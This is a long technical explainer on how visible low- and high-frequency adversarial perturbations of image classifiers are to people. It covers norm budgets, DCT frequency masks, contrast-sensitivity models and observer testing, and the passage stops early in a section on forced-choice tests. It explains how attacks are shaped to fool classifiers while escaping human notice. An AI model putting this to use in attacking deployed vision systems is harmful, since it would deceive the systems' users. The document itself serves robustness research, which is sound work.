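# Visibility of low-frequency and high-frequency adversarial perturbations

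## What the budgets limit and what "low frequency" means

A classifier is a program that assigns an image to a category, such as "giant panda" or "school bus". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong category. A person looking at the changed image typically sees the same picture, often with no visible difference. Researchers call a method for finding such changes an attack. They usually compare attacks under a perturbation budget, which is an upper limit on some norm of the change (a single number for its overall size).

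The budget is supposed to approximate what people can see. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) describes a case where it does this badly. Its budget, taken from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences, let each pixel value change by at most 16 of 255 grey levels. Within that limit, ordinary perturbations looked imperceptible to Sharma and colleagues, but perturbations that varied slowly and smoothly across the image were noticeable. They judged sample images by eye and did not test observers, but the discrepancy still needs explaining, because both kinds of perturbation met the same limit.

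*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) had meanwhile described its smooth perturbations as imperceptible. The two reports conflict less than it seems, because the mean squared errors in Guo and colleagues' paper correspond to a typical change of 2 or 3 grey levels per value, far below a ceiling of 16. We therefore can't say whether low-frequency perturbations are easier to see "at the same norm" without specifying the norm and what it holds fixed.

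### The two usual norms

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of the ImageNet photo collection, therefore consists of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. A perturbation is a list of equally many changes, δ₁, δ₂ and so on. Its two usual norms are:

- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the square root of the summed squared changes;
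- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.

The competition's L-infinity budget was thus 16/255. Half of that, 8/255, is also still common. For example, *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) uses it to attack models that answer questions about images, with perturbations restricted to a low or a high band of frequencies. Some papers count pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so 16, 16/255 and 0.063 can all mean the same budget. An L2 figure needs the same conversion, and it also grows with the number of pixels, unlike an L-infinity figure.

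### Frequencies and masks

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats across an image. Broad shading from one side of a picture to the other has a low frequency, and fine grain has a high one. In a stored image, frequency is usually measured in cycles per pixel, with a maximum of 0.5, where light and dark alternate from each pixel to the next. The eye, however, responds to cycles per degree of the visual field. Seshadrinathan, Pappas and colleagues (2009), in *Image Quality Assessment*, point out that this frequency rises as a viewer steps back from the screen, because the same pattern then spans fewer degrees.

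To control the frequencies in a perturbation, attackers mostly use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), the same tool that underlies JPEG compression. It rewrites a d by d image as a weighted sum of d × d fixed patterns. With pixels numbered from 0 by i₁ and i₂, the pattern with indices j₁ and j₂ is

cos[π(i₁ + ½)j₁/d] × cos[π(i₂ + ½)j₂/d].

This pattern's weight, or coefficient, is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the image and the pattern, multiplied by a scale factor. Each index counts half-cycles across the image, so index j corresponds to j/(2d) cycles per pixel. The coefficient at (0, 0) is proportional to the image's average brightness.

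A low-frequency mask keeps the n by n coefficients with the lowest indices and sets the rest to zero; the inverse transform then turns the result back into pixels. Sharma and colleagues did this separately in each colour channel, with d = 299 and n from 256 down to 32. Guo and colleagues state the cut-off as a ratio r, so that n = rd. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a more recent attack, divides each side of the coefficient grid by 4. These choices sit further apart than the shared label suggests:

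| Mask | Image side d | n | Coefficients kept | Shortest repeat along a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, widest | 299 | 256 | 73.3% | 2.3 pixels |
| Sharma and colleagues, main comparisons | 299 | 128 | 18.3% | 4.7 pixels |
| *GSBA$^K$* | 224 | 56 | 6.25% | 8.1 pixels |
| Guo and colleagues, r = 1/8 | 224 | 28 | 1.6% | 17 pixels |
| Sharma and colleagues, narrowest | 299 | 32 | 1.1% | 19 pixels |

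At n = 128, the low-frequency mask still admits a ripple that repeats about every five pixels, which few people would call smooth. For a fair comparison, Sharma and colleagues built a high-frequency mask that keeps the same number of coefficients. At n = 128, it deletes roughly the lowest 270 by 270 coefficients and keeps an L-shaped border about 29 rows and columns wide. The term "high frequency" can also mislead, because this border includes patterns that alternate quickly in one direction and do not vary at all in the other.

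Some attacks apply the transform to small blocks instead of the whole image. *AdvSplat* (2026), an attack on models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, keeps the lowest s by s coefficients within each block, under an L-infinity bound. This differs from restricting the whole image to low frequencies, because neighbouring blocks can take unrelated values and the perturbation may jump at their borders. With only one coefficient per block, the perturbation is a patchwork of flat squares, whose edges produce high frequencies in a DCT of the whole image. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) instead draws its perturbations from Perlin noise, a cloud-like texture from computer graphics that favours low frequencies without a hard cut-off.

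Attackers filter perturbations this way mostly to shrink the search. An attacker who has the classifier's internals can compute how to change each pixel, but one who can only submit images and read the outputs has to try one direction after another and see which help. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels offers 150,528 independent directions, most of them useless; at r = 1/8, Guo and colleagues searched 2,352. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) also shrinks the search, by keeping only the first few DCT patterns along each image axis. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) identifies the number of search dimensions as one of two main bottlenecks for attackers who see only the final label. Having fewer directions cannot fully explain why low frequencies work well, since Sharma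 and colleagues got worse results with equally small masks on other bands. None of these reasons concerns what people see, so if smooth perturbations are more visible, that is a side effect of the search strategy.

### L2 counts every frequency alike

With the scale factors that Guo and colleagues use, the DCT leaves the L2 norm unchanged. Writing V for the coefficients of a perturbation δ,

δ₁² + δ₂² + … = V₁² + V₂² + …

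This is Parseval's identity. It holds because the cosine patterns, once scaled, have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The transform therefore only rotates the axes (possibly with a reflection), which does not change a vector's length. Wang and Bovik (2009) note in *Mean Squared Error* that this property distinguishes L2 from the other Lp norms.

A coefficient of 1,000 adds 1,000,000 to the squared L2 norm whether it belongs to the broadest shading or the finest grain. An L2 budget therefore weights all frequencies equally, including those that people see poorly. A mask, however, changes how the budget is distributed. With n = 32 on a 299-pixel image, the whole budget falls on 1.1% of the coefficients, so their average energy (squared coefficient) is about 87 times what it would be if the same total were spread over all the coefficients.

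### L-infinity caps the peak

An L-infinity budget of 16 levels does not determine a perturbation's energy or layout. Suppose every one of the 268,203 values moves up or down by exactly 16. The L-infinity norm is then 16 and the L2 norm is 16 × √268,203, or about 8,290, however the signs are arranged. If all the signs are positive, the image becomes uniformly brighter, which is a change at zero frequency. Alternating signs give a one-pixel checkerboard, at the top of the frequency range, and random signs give static.

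A sinusoidal ripple that peaks at 16 has less energy because it passes through zero between +16 and −16. Its mean square is half the squared peak, 128 instead of 256, so its L2 norm is about 5,860 whether the ripple is slow or fast. If the pattern varies in both directions, as a product of two cosines, the norm drops to about 4,140.

Two attacks that both use their full L-infinity budget can differ in energy by a factor of two or more, and the smooth one will usually have less. Many attacks push nearly every value to the limit, which a smooth pattern cannot do unless it is flat. Extra energy is therefore unlikely to explain why the smooth perturbations of Sharma and colleagues stood out.

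An L2 budget converted from an L-infinity limit can allow much larger changes to individual values. Brunner and colleagues wanted an L2 threshold to match an L-infinity limit of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, for images of this same size, and chose 25.89, which is 0.05 × √268,203. The two limits match only if every value changes by the full 0.05. With the same L2 budget, an attacker could leave 99% of the values alone and change the remaining 1% by 0.5, half the range from black to white. Applying a frequency mask to a perturbation already at the L-infinity limit can also push some pixels past it, and clipping those pixels restores frequencies that the mask had removed. Papers should therefore report the norm and frequency content of the final image.

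A demonstration by Wang and Bovik shows how much the arrangement of pixel changes matters to a viewer. They made one version of a photograph by adding a constant to every pixel, and another by randomly adding or subtracting the same constant at each pixel. Every pixel changed by 20 levels in both versions, so the mean squared error was 400 each time and the L2 and L-infinity norms also matched. The first version looked nearly untouched, while the second looked badly degraded. They scored 0.982 and 0.403 respectively on SSIM, a computed index of structural similarity on which 1 means identical.

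In that pair, the perturbation with the lowest possible frequency was the less objectionable one. Sharma and colleagues found the lower-frequency perturbation more objectionable when they compared smooth blotches with the output of an unrestricted attack. Visibility depends on the eye's contrast sensitivity, which peaks at intermediate frequencies, so a rule that visibility simply rises as frequency falls cannot explain both results.

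### An argument that low frequencies distort more

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, offered a mathematical reason to treat low frequencies as the costly ones, with no appeal to eyesight. They worked with a third norm, L1, the sum of the absolute changes, and with the discrete Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT that uses complex-valued waves. For an original image x and a changed image x′ they proved that

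‖x − x′‖₁ ≥ |X₀ − X₀′|,

where X₀ is the zero-frequency coefficient, simply the sum of all pixel values. They then reasoned as follows. Take a fixed amount of spectral energy. If it goes into low frequencies, the right-hand side grows and forces the pixel distortion up; if it goes into high frequencies, the right-hand side stays put. An attacker who wants a small distortion should therefore aim high.

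The inequality is correct, but a bound of the same form holds for every frequency. The proof uses the fact that the size of a sum cannot exceed the sum of the sizes. Every other coefficient Xₖ is also a sum of pixel values, each multiplied by a complex number of size 1, so the same proof gives ‖x − x′‖₁ ≥ |Xₖ − Xₖ′| for every k. Moving energy from the lowest coefficient to a higher one lowers one bound and raises another. The proposition as stated also covers only overall brightness, not the band of slow variations that a low-frequency attack uses.

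By Parseval's theorem, perturbations with equal spectral energy have equal L2 norms whatever their frequency, so the conclusion fails for L2. Their L1 norms can differ slightly, but this difference comes from the shape of the pattern. At equal L2 norm, a flat shift (the lowest frequency) and a one-pixel checkerboard (the highest) both reach the largest possible L1 norm. A sinusoid reaches about 90% of that maximum at both low and high frequencies, except at a few frequencies that align with the pixel grid.

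Wang and colleagues also measured four standard attacks on 200 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs, and found that the attacks changed mostly the middle and high frequencies. However, their measure divides each coefficient's change by the original coefficient. Photographs have little energy at high frequencies, so an equal absolute change scores far higher there, and the maps probably exaggerate how much the attacks favor higher frequencies. The paper also assumes that people notice high-frequency changes less. That may well be true for many images, but it is a claim about vision and can't be derived from an inequality between norms.

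### Three meanings of "visible"

"Visible" has several meanings even when the norm and the mask are fixed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) classifies attackers by the constraints they work under, and three of its categories correspond to three questions about an image.

Gilmer and colleagues call a change to an image an indistinguishable perturbation if an observer cannot tell the changed image from the original. They chose the word "indistinguishable" because it stresses the comparison with a starting point. They also allow for degrees, expressed as the probability that an observer can tell the two images apart. The comparison makes sense only for someone who has the original or remembers it well.

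An input is non-suspicious if it does not look odd on its own, even if the change is visible beside the original. If a photograph is brightened by 16 levels, an observer who flips between the versions will probably notice the change, but one who sees only the brighter version has no reason to suspect anything. *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack that relies on this difference. It changes the background much more than the foreground, provided that the background does not start to draw attention. Removing the norm budget, as "unrestricted" attacks do, does not guarantee that the changes go unnoticed. In the human study *SCOOTER* (2025), which gathered more than 30,000 ratings, people easily told authentic images from ones modified by unrestricted attacks, although earlier papers had called these attacks imperceptible.

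In the content-preserving case, the image must still show the same thing, even if the changes are obvious. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The audience will tolerate visible cropping or borders as long as it can follow the fight. Norms are especially poor guides to whether content is preserved. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) observes that a slight shift or rotation, almost undetectable to a person, can produce a large norm, while two images from different categories can be very close together.

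The answers to these questions can differ for the same perturbation. Sharma and colleagues called their smooth perturbations perceptible, but said that one example still appeared to be a standing woman. By their account, then, the perturbed image could be told apart from the original and its content was still recognizable. They did not test whether someone who had never seen the original would find the picture odd. Soft blotches might pass for uneven lighting, and fine grain might pass for noise from a cheap camera; neither norm measures how odd a picture looks. The claim that low-frequency perturbations are easier to see at the same norm is about telling two images apart.

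## Predicting which frequencies the eye will notice

People can see weaker changes to an image at some spatial frequencies than at others. Vision scientists measure this with gratings, which are light and dark stripes on an even grey field. They raise the contrast of the stripes (half the difference between the brightest and darkest points, divided by the average brightness) until an observer just detects them. The inverse of that threshold is the observer's contrast sensitivity, so someone who needs a contrast of 1% has a sensitivity of 100. The contrast sensitivity function is a graph of sensitivity against spatial frequency.

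To predict whether a perturbation will be visible, we convert its frequencies from cycles per pixel to cycles per degree and read the thresholds off this function. These thresholds are for faint stripes on plain grey, so we then have to correct them for the picture's brightness, texture and colour, and for the size of the pattern.

Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, measured sensitivity to gratings of different frequencies, and their measurements still serve as a reference. They tested themselves, each adjusting the contrast of a grating on a bright screen until it was barely detectable. With a patterned area 2 degrees wide, sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell at lower and higher frequencies. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity*,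 tested 170 people using a popular chart named after the two. They found that the boundary between visible and invisible stripes on the chart is not the viewer's real sensitivity curve, though it appears to be.

A perturbation mixes many frequencies, so thresholds for single gratings would be of little use if the frequencies interacted strongly. Campbell and Robson tested for such interactions with square-wave gratings, whose sharp-edged stripes are the sum of a smooth ripple and weaker ripples at higher odd multiples of its frequency. Above 0.8 cycles per degree, only the basic ripple affected the threshold. Observers could not tell the square wave from a smooth one until the ripple at three times the basic frequency reached its own threshold. As a first approximation, we can therefore compare each component of a perturbation with its own threshold.

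Below 0.8 cycles per degree, square waves were easier to detect than their fundamental frequency alone would suggest, because they also contain higher frequencies to which the eye is more sensitive. Some block-based attacks produce a coarse patchwork of flat squares, which should therefore be easier to see than smooth blotches of the same width and strength.

### From cycles per pixel to cycles per degree

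A pixel of width p, seen from a distance D, spans about 57.3 × p/D degrees of the visual field. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, assume a screen with 31.5 pixels per centimetre and a viewer 60 cm away. Each pixel then spans 0.0303 degrees, which makes 33 pixels per degree. For the viewer, the DCT pattern with index j on an image d pixels wide therefore has a frequency of

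f = (pixels per degree) × j/(2d).

An image 299 pixels wide covers 9.5 cm of this screen, or about 9 degrees of visual angle. A low-frequency mask with n = 32 keeps frequencies up to about 1.8 cycles per degree, and one with n = 128 keeps them up to about 7. The finest pattern the pixels can show is 0.5 cycles per pixel, or 16.5 cycles per degree.

These figures hold only if each image pixel occupies one screen pixel. Doubling the picture's size on the screen has the same effect as halving the viewing distance. This matters for small images, which may need enlarging before people can see what they show. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 photograph enlarged eight times has about 4 image pixels per degree, so its finest possible ripple has only about 2 cycles per degree. A "high-frequency" perturbation of that photograph would reach the eye at nearly the same frequency as the edge of the n = 32 mask on the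 larger image.

At the other extreme, a display could match the limit of human resolution, which *DCT Basis Function Visibility* (Watson, Solomon and colleagues, 1994) puts at about 60 cycles per degree. That requires 120 pixels per degree, roughly what a 300-dot-per-inch print provides at 23 inches. On such a display, the n = 32 mask would end at 6.4 cycles per degree, and the finest pixel noise would be at the limit of vision.

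### Why sensitivity peaks in the middle

Sensitivity falls at high frequencies mainly because the eye's optics blur fine stripes before they reach the retina. It falls at low frequencies because of lateral inhibition, in which nerve cells dampen their neighbours' responses. This preserves local differences but cancels much of the change that neighbouring cells share, such as broad shading.

Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024) built both effects into *castleCSF*, a current model of contrast sensitivity fitted to measurements from 18 studies. The model's typical error is 3.59 decibels, a factor of about 1.5, and observers differ by about as much. Predicted thresholds that differ by less than this are best treated as equal.

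Lateral inhibition weakens when a pattern flickers, and the eye then stays highly sensitive to low spatial frequencies. Switching quickly between an original image and its perturbed version makes the perturbation flicker, so low-frequency changes are probably easier to spot this way than when the images are side by side.

Sensitivity also declines with distance from the point where a person is looking, and it declines faster for fine patterns. In a picture 9 degrees wide, the corners are more than 6 degrees from the centre. A viewer looking at the centre may miss fine grain in the corners, but is more likely to notice a broad blotch there that would be equally visible if looked at directly.

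The eye's sensitivity to pure colour differences, with no change in brightness, does not fall at low frequencies. Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence of lateral inhibition in the isolated colour pathways. A gradual change in colour across an image can therefore be visible when an equally gradual change in brightness is not. Attacks that change the red, green and blue values separately will usually produce both kinds of change. The colour pathways also resolve less detail, and Ashraf and colleagues cite one estimate that the finest visible red-green stripes are at about 12 cycles per degree.

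### The Ahumada–Peterson formula

Albert Ahumada and Heidi Peterson published a formula in 1992 that predicts thresholds for DCT patterns directly. They wanted to know how coarsely a compression program could round each coefficient before people noticed. Deng and Karam use the formula to set limits for an attack. With logarithms to base 10, it is

log T = log[T_min / (r + (1 − r)cos²θ)] + K(log f − log f_min)².

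T is the smallest change in luminance that an observer detects, measured at the peak of the pattern in candelas per square metre (cd/m²), and f is the pattern's frequency in cycles per degree. The other quantities depend on the background luminance L, except for r, which is 0.7:

- T_min, the lowest threshold, is L/94.7 if L is above 13.45 cd/m². In dimmer conditions it is (L/13.45)^0.649 × 13.45/94.7.
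- f_min, the frequency with the lowest threshold, is 6.78 × (L/300)^0.182 up to 300 cd/m² and 6.78 above that.
- K, which controls how steeply thresholds rise on either side, is 3.125 × (L/300)^0.0706 up to 300 cd/m² and 3.125 above that.

The term with θ applies to patterns that vary both horizontally and vertically. These patterns are the sum of two tilted ripples, which the visual system combines imperfectly. For square pixels, sin θ = 2k₁k₂/(k₁² + k₂²), where k₁ and k₂ are the two DCT indices. A pattern that varies in only one direction has θ = 0 and needs no correction. When the indices are equal, the correction raises the threshold by a factor of 1/0.7, or 43%.

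Deng and Karam assume a screen that ranges from 0 to 175 cd/m² and use the luminance of its middle grey, about 88 cd/m². At that luminance, T_min is 0.93 cd/m² (about 1% of the background), f_min is 5.4 cycles per degree and K is 2.87. The formula plots as a symmetrical parabola on logarithmic axes. The threshold is 1.8 times T_min at twice or half f_min, and 11 times T_min at four times or a quarter of f_min.

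To compare these thresholds with DCT coefficients, Deng and Karam convert luminance to grey levels and divide by the scale factors of an 8 by 8 transform. They also multiply by an adjustable factor, which is 2 in their published matrix, so the matrix entries are twice the values from their threshold equation. The doubling does not affect comparisons between frequencies. Some of the 64 entries are below, with their corresponding frequencies and peak changes.

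| DCT indices | Cycles per degree | Largest coefficient allowed | Peak change in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 34.61 | 4.3 |
| (0, 1) | 2.1 | 24.48 | 4.3 |
| (0, 3) | 6.2 | 7.81 | 1.4 |
| (1, 3) | 6.5 | 6.32 | 1.6 |
| (3, 3) | 8.8 | 10.27 | 2.6 |
| (0, 7) | 14.4 | 25.20 | 4.5 |
| (7, 7) | 20.4 | 68.78 | 17 |

The limits in the top row and left column are lowest at index 3, close to the peak of sensitivity. The lowest entries in the whole matrix are at (1, 3) and (3, 1), and the highest is at (7, 7), the finest diagonal pattern. Because the DCT preserves the L2 norm, each entry is also the L2 norm of its pattern within the block when the pattern is at its limit. The limit for the pattern at (7, 7) therefore allows 10.9 times the L2 norm allowed at (1, 3), although an L2 budget weights both patterns equally.

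An L-infinity budget predicts visibility no better. A ripple that peaks at 16 grey levels in a single block is nearly 12 times its visibility threshold at (0, 3) but just below it at (7, 7). Well above threshold, apparent contrast tends to vary less between frequencies than thresholds do, so the ratio of 12 does not measure how conspicuous the ripple is. The formula is therefore most useful for deciding whether a change is visible at all.

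### The same perturbation at three distances

The formula is easiest to apply to patterns that vary only across or only down the image. The table compares the edge of the n = 32 mask, the edge of the n = 128 mask and the pixel limit on a 299-pixel image, viewed from 30 cm, the assumed 60 cm and 120 cm. Each threshold is given as a multiple of the lowest one. The last column uses the same adjustment for luminance, but with constants from Watson and colleagues, who measured thresholds at 16, 32 and 64 pixels per degree and refitted the model.

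| Distance | Pattern | Cycles per degree | Threshold, Deng and Karam | Threshold, Watson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | n = 32 edge | 0.9 | 60 | 2.7 |
| 30 cm | n = 128 edge | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 30 cm | Pixel limit | 8.3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 60 cm | n = 32 edge | 1.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 60 cm | n = 128 edge | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 60 cm | Pixel limit | 16.5 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 120 cm | n = 32 edge | 3.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
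| 120 cm | n = 128 edge | 14.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 120 cm | Pixel limit | 33 | 58 | 56 |

With Deng and Karam's constants, the slow ripple and the finest ripple are equally hard to see from 60 cm, where their frequencies are 1.8 and 16.5 cycles per degree. From 120 cm, the slow ripple is near the peak of sensitivity and the fine one needs 58 times the minimum contrast. From 30 cm, the fine ripple is easier to see. The image file and the norms are the same at all three distances, so they cannot determine on their own which ripple is easier to see.

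Because the parabola is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, two frequencies have equal thresholds when their geometric mean, √(f₁ × f₂), equals f_min. This explains the tie between 1.8 and 16.5, whose geometric mean is 5.4, the same as f_min. When a viewer steps back, both frequencies rise by the same factor, so their geometric mean rises above f_min and the lower frequency becomes the easier one to see.

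The distance at which the slow ripple becomes easier to see than the fine one is less certain. Watson and colleagues found that sensitivity in bright conditions peaks at 3.68 cycles per degree, compared with 6.78 for the older constants, and falls more gradually on both sides. With their values, the two ripples are equally visible at about 33 cm, and at 60 cm the slow one is more than six times easier to see. Their fit has a typical error of 2.94 decibels, a factor of 1.4, and departs systematically from the data in some places. The two sets of constants differ by much more than that at low frequencies, giving thresholds of 60 and 2.7 for the same ripple at 30 cm. With either set, stepping back hides the fine ripple sooner than the slow one.

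The tie at 60 cm also holds only for ripples in a single direction. A one-pixel checkerboard is the finest diagonal pattern, at 23 cycles per degree, and its threshold is 20 times the minimum with Deng and Karam's constants. The threshold for the diagonal pattern at the corner of the n = 32 mask is only 3 times the minimum. The table therefore understates how hard it is to see high-frequency perturbations with strong diagonal components.

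These numbers help explain what Sharma and colleagues saw. Viewed from 60 cm, their main low-frequency mask, n = 128, reaches 7 cycles per degree along each axis and 10 on the diagonal, so it includes the peak under either set of constants. It also confines the whole perturbation to that range. If an unrestricted attack spread its energy evenly over all coefficients, only 18% would fall there, and much of the rest would be at frequencies people see poorly. The label "low-frequency" is misleading here because, for a viewer at a desk, the mask selects low and middle frequencies, including the most visible ones.

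### Brightness, texture and colour

Visibility thresholds vary across a real picture because it is not uniformly grey. Watson's *Visually optimal DCT quantization matrices for individual images* corrects for brightness by multiplying a block's threshold by (block brightness / average brightness)^0.649. A block half as bright as average then has a threshold 36% lower. *GreedyFool* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a curve that has higher thresholds in shadows. The smallest noticeable change on this curve is 3 grey levels against middle grey, 6 against white and 20 against black.

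The disagreement comes partly from the units. Watson's basic rule treats light as proportional to grey level, but on an ordinary screen one extra level adds much less light near black than near white. A small threshold in luminance can therefore correspond to a large one in grey levels. Watson allows for this by multiplying the exponent by the screen's gamma, which describes how far the screen departs from proportionality. It is safer to convert grey levels to luminance using the actual screen's response before applying either the formula or the correction. Errors will probably be largest in very dark areas.

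Brightness also affects which frequencies are more visible. In the Ahumada–Peterson formula, lowering the background from 88 to 10 cd/m² moves the peak sensitivity from 5.4 to about 3.7 cycles per degree. The slow and fine ripples are then equally visible at about 41 cm instead of 60, so in a dim picture the slow ripple becomes the more visible one at a shorter viewing distance. Campbell and Robson likewise found that the whole sensitivity curve shifted to lower frequencies when they dimmed their screen from 500 to 0.05 cd/m².

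Texture hides changes through masking, in which a pattern already in the picture raises the threshold for another. In Watson's rule, if the original coefficient c is larger than its plain threshold t, the new threshold is

m = t × (c/t)^w,

where w is typically about 0.7. A coefficient at ten times its threshold thus makes a change to the same coefficient five times harder to see. Watson and colleagues later measured masking with one observer and single 8 by 8 blocks and obtained a w of about 0.4, for which the same increase is only 2.5 times. Predictions for busy pictures should allow for that range.

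Their experiment also tested masking between different frequencies. In the model they fitted, a mask has less effect the further its frequency is from the test pattern's, and the range of frequencies that have an effect widens as the test frequency rises. For example, in their set-up a ripple at index (0, 1) has about 2 cycles per degree and one at (0, 7) has about 14. If the low-frequency ripple is already in the image at half the screen's full range, the model doubles the threshold for the high-frequency one, but a high-frequency ripple of the same strength leaves the threshold for the low-frequency one unchanged.

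Grass or gravel may hide fine grain but leave a broad blotch visible. This inference rests on one person's thresholds for isolated blocks, but simpler masking rules cannot represent this difference at all. Liu and colleagues, for example, divide the visibility of a change by the standard deviation of the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels, so texture lowers the estimated visibility of smooth and fine changes by the same factor.

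Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Perception Improvement for Free*, combine texture and brightness in a single limit for each pixel:

limit = texture term + brightness term − 0.3 × (the smaller of the two).

The subtraction allows for overlap between the two effects. If each alone permitted a change of 10 grey levels, the formula would permit 17 rather than 20. The method calculates this limit from a greyscale copy of the image and applies it unchanged to red, green and blue, although equal changes in the three channels are not equally visible.

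Ahumada, Watson and Peterson extended the threshold formula to colour in 1993 by adding a red-green channel and a blue channel to luminance. A change is visible if it exceeds the threshold in any of the three. The two colour channels keep their full sensitivity only up to a quarter of the corner frequency for luminance, above which thresholds begin to rise. For the screen in their worked example, which has an average luminance of 40 cd/m², we can calculate how large a change in each primary colour must be:

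| Frequency | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 cycles per degree | 1 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| 4.7 cycles per degree | 1 | 3.7 | 10.4 |

The table lists thresholds relative to green at the same frequency. A blue ripple at 4.7 cycles per degree can be ten times as strong as a green one before it becomes visible, but for broad blotches the ratio drops to about four, because the eye then detects the colour itself. Liu and colleagues weight red by 0.299, green by 0.587 and blue by 0.114 at every frequency, which implies relative thresholds of 1 for green, 2.0 for red and 5.1 for blue. Compared with the table, these weights understate how hard it is to see red patterns at both frequencies and fine blue patterns, but overstate how hard it is to see broad blue ones.

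Deng and Karam's images fit this account. Their low-frequency perturbation mostly caused colour artefacts, while the middle- and high-frequency ones added faint texture. Predicting whether the eye will notice a low-frequency attack should therefore include colour thresholds, even if the brightness changes are small.

### Smooth patterns that fill the image

The block method is weakest on the perturbations that low-frequency attacks produce. At 33 pixels per degree, an 8 by 8 pixel block is 0.24 degrees wide, which is less than half a cycle at 1.8 cycles per degree.

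The whole image, by contrast, holds 16 cycles of the same ripple. Campbell and Robson noted that thresholds rise noticeably when fewer than four cycles are visible. When they widened the patterned area from 2 to 10 degrees, sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree increased substantially.

The model of Ashraf and colleagues expresses the effect of size as a factor in sensitivity,

ρ × √(a_x / (1 + a_x/a)),

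where ρ is the frequency, a is the pattern's area and a_x is a critical area beyond which extra size stops helping. For a small pattern this is close to ρ√a, which is simply the number of cycles across it. The critical area is smaller for fine patterns. A ripple at the pixel limit already has four cycles within one block, so it has less to gain from filling the image than a ripple that starts with less than half a cycle. Thresholds for single blocks therefore understate the visibility of smooth, image-wide patterns more than that of fine ones.

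Repetition makes fine patterns somewhat easier to see, because an observer has more places to notice them. Ahumada and colleagues suggest dividing the threshold by the fourth root of the number of contributing blocks, which is 4 for 256 blocks. A 299-pixel image has about 1,400 blocks, so its threshold would be divided by about 6. This correction is the same for every frequency, so it lowers the thresholds without changing their order.

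A block matrix also has no entries for most of the frequencies in an n = 32 mask. The matrix's lowest nonzero frequency, at index 1, is 2.1 cycles per degree at this distance, while the mask's frequencies stop at 1.8 along each axis. Slower changes appear mainly as differences in average brightness between neighbouring blocks, which are recorded in the coefficient at (0, 0). The formula gives no threshold there because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so Deng and Karam use the luminance threshold from index 1. Watson and colleagues describe another working hypothesis, that sensitivity to a uniform block equals the peak sensitivity. This would lower the limit at (0, 0) in Deng and Karam's matrix from 34.61 to about 10.8.

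Using the parabola directly at very low frequencies gives absurd thresholds. One full cycle across the 299-pixel image has a frequency of 0.11 cycles per degree, and the formula gives it a threshold more than 100 million times the minimum. In *Effects of average-luminance surrounds on the visibility of sine-wave gratings*, McCann and Hall (1980) showed observers a single cycle stretched over widths from 0.63 to 10 degrees, on a black surround. One observer's sensitivities were 14, 16, 15, 14 and 22, almost constant over a sixteenfold range of frequency. They concluded that below 2 cycles per degree, sensitivity depends on the number of cycles and not on frequency itself.

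Broad grey areas on both sides of the cycle also made the observers about four times more sensitive to it. Even without them, the sensitivity was 14, which corresponds to a contrast of about 7%, or 9 grey levels around a middle grey if light is proportional to grey level. A slow change that peaks at 16 levels would exceed that contrast. McCann and Hall used a much dimmer screen than Deng and Karam assume, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is incompatible with a threshold millions of times the minimum.

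Ashraf and colleagues avoid the problem by not letting sensitivity fall below a floor at low frequencies. Ahumada and colleagues used a simpler method in their 1993 revision, keeping the threshold flat below the corner frequency. They knew that real luminance sensitivity falls there, but a flat threshold guarantees that no new compression errors become visible when a viewer steps back. With their constants and the 88 cd/m² screen, the threshold at the edge of the n = 32 mask is at its minimum from all three distances. At the pixel limit, the threshold is 1.15 times the minimum from 30 cm, 2.7 times from 60 cm and 13 times from 120 cm.

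When a perturbation covers the whole image and the viewing distance is unknown, the flat curve is the more cautious choice because it does not assume that low frequencies are hard to see. When the screen and distance are known, a model that includes pattern size, such as castleCSF, is preferable to the block matrix. On the flat curve, low and high frequencies are almost equally visible to a viewer close to the screen, and low frequencies become relatively easier to see as the viewer moves back.

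## Measuring visibility with people

Threshold formulas describe what an average observer can see when looking at simple patterns on a grey background. Finding out whether people notice a particular perturbation in a particular photograph requires showing it to them, and the result depends heavily on the question they are asked.

The claim that low-frequency perturbations are easier to see than high-frequency ones of the same norm is about telling a perturbed image from its original, so a test of it must let people compare the two. In much of the published evidence, people instead judged single images, picked the more realistic of two, or named objects.

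### Forced choice or adjustment

A same-or-different test is the simplest to run. The observer sees a pair of images and says whether they match. But people vary in how sure they want to be before they answer "different", so two observers with equally good eyesight can give that answer at very different rates. Catch trials, in which the two images are identical, partly show how readily each observer answers "different". If someone calls 10% of identical pairs different, a rate of 15% on perturbed pairs is weak evidence that they saw the perturbations.

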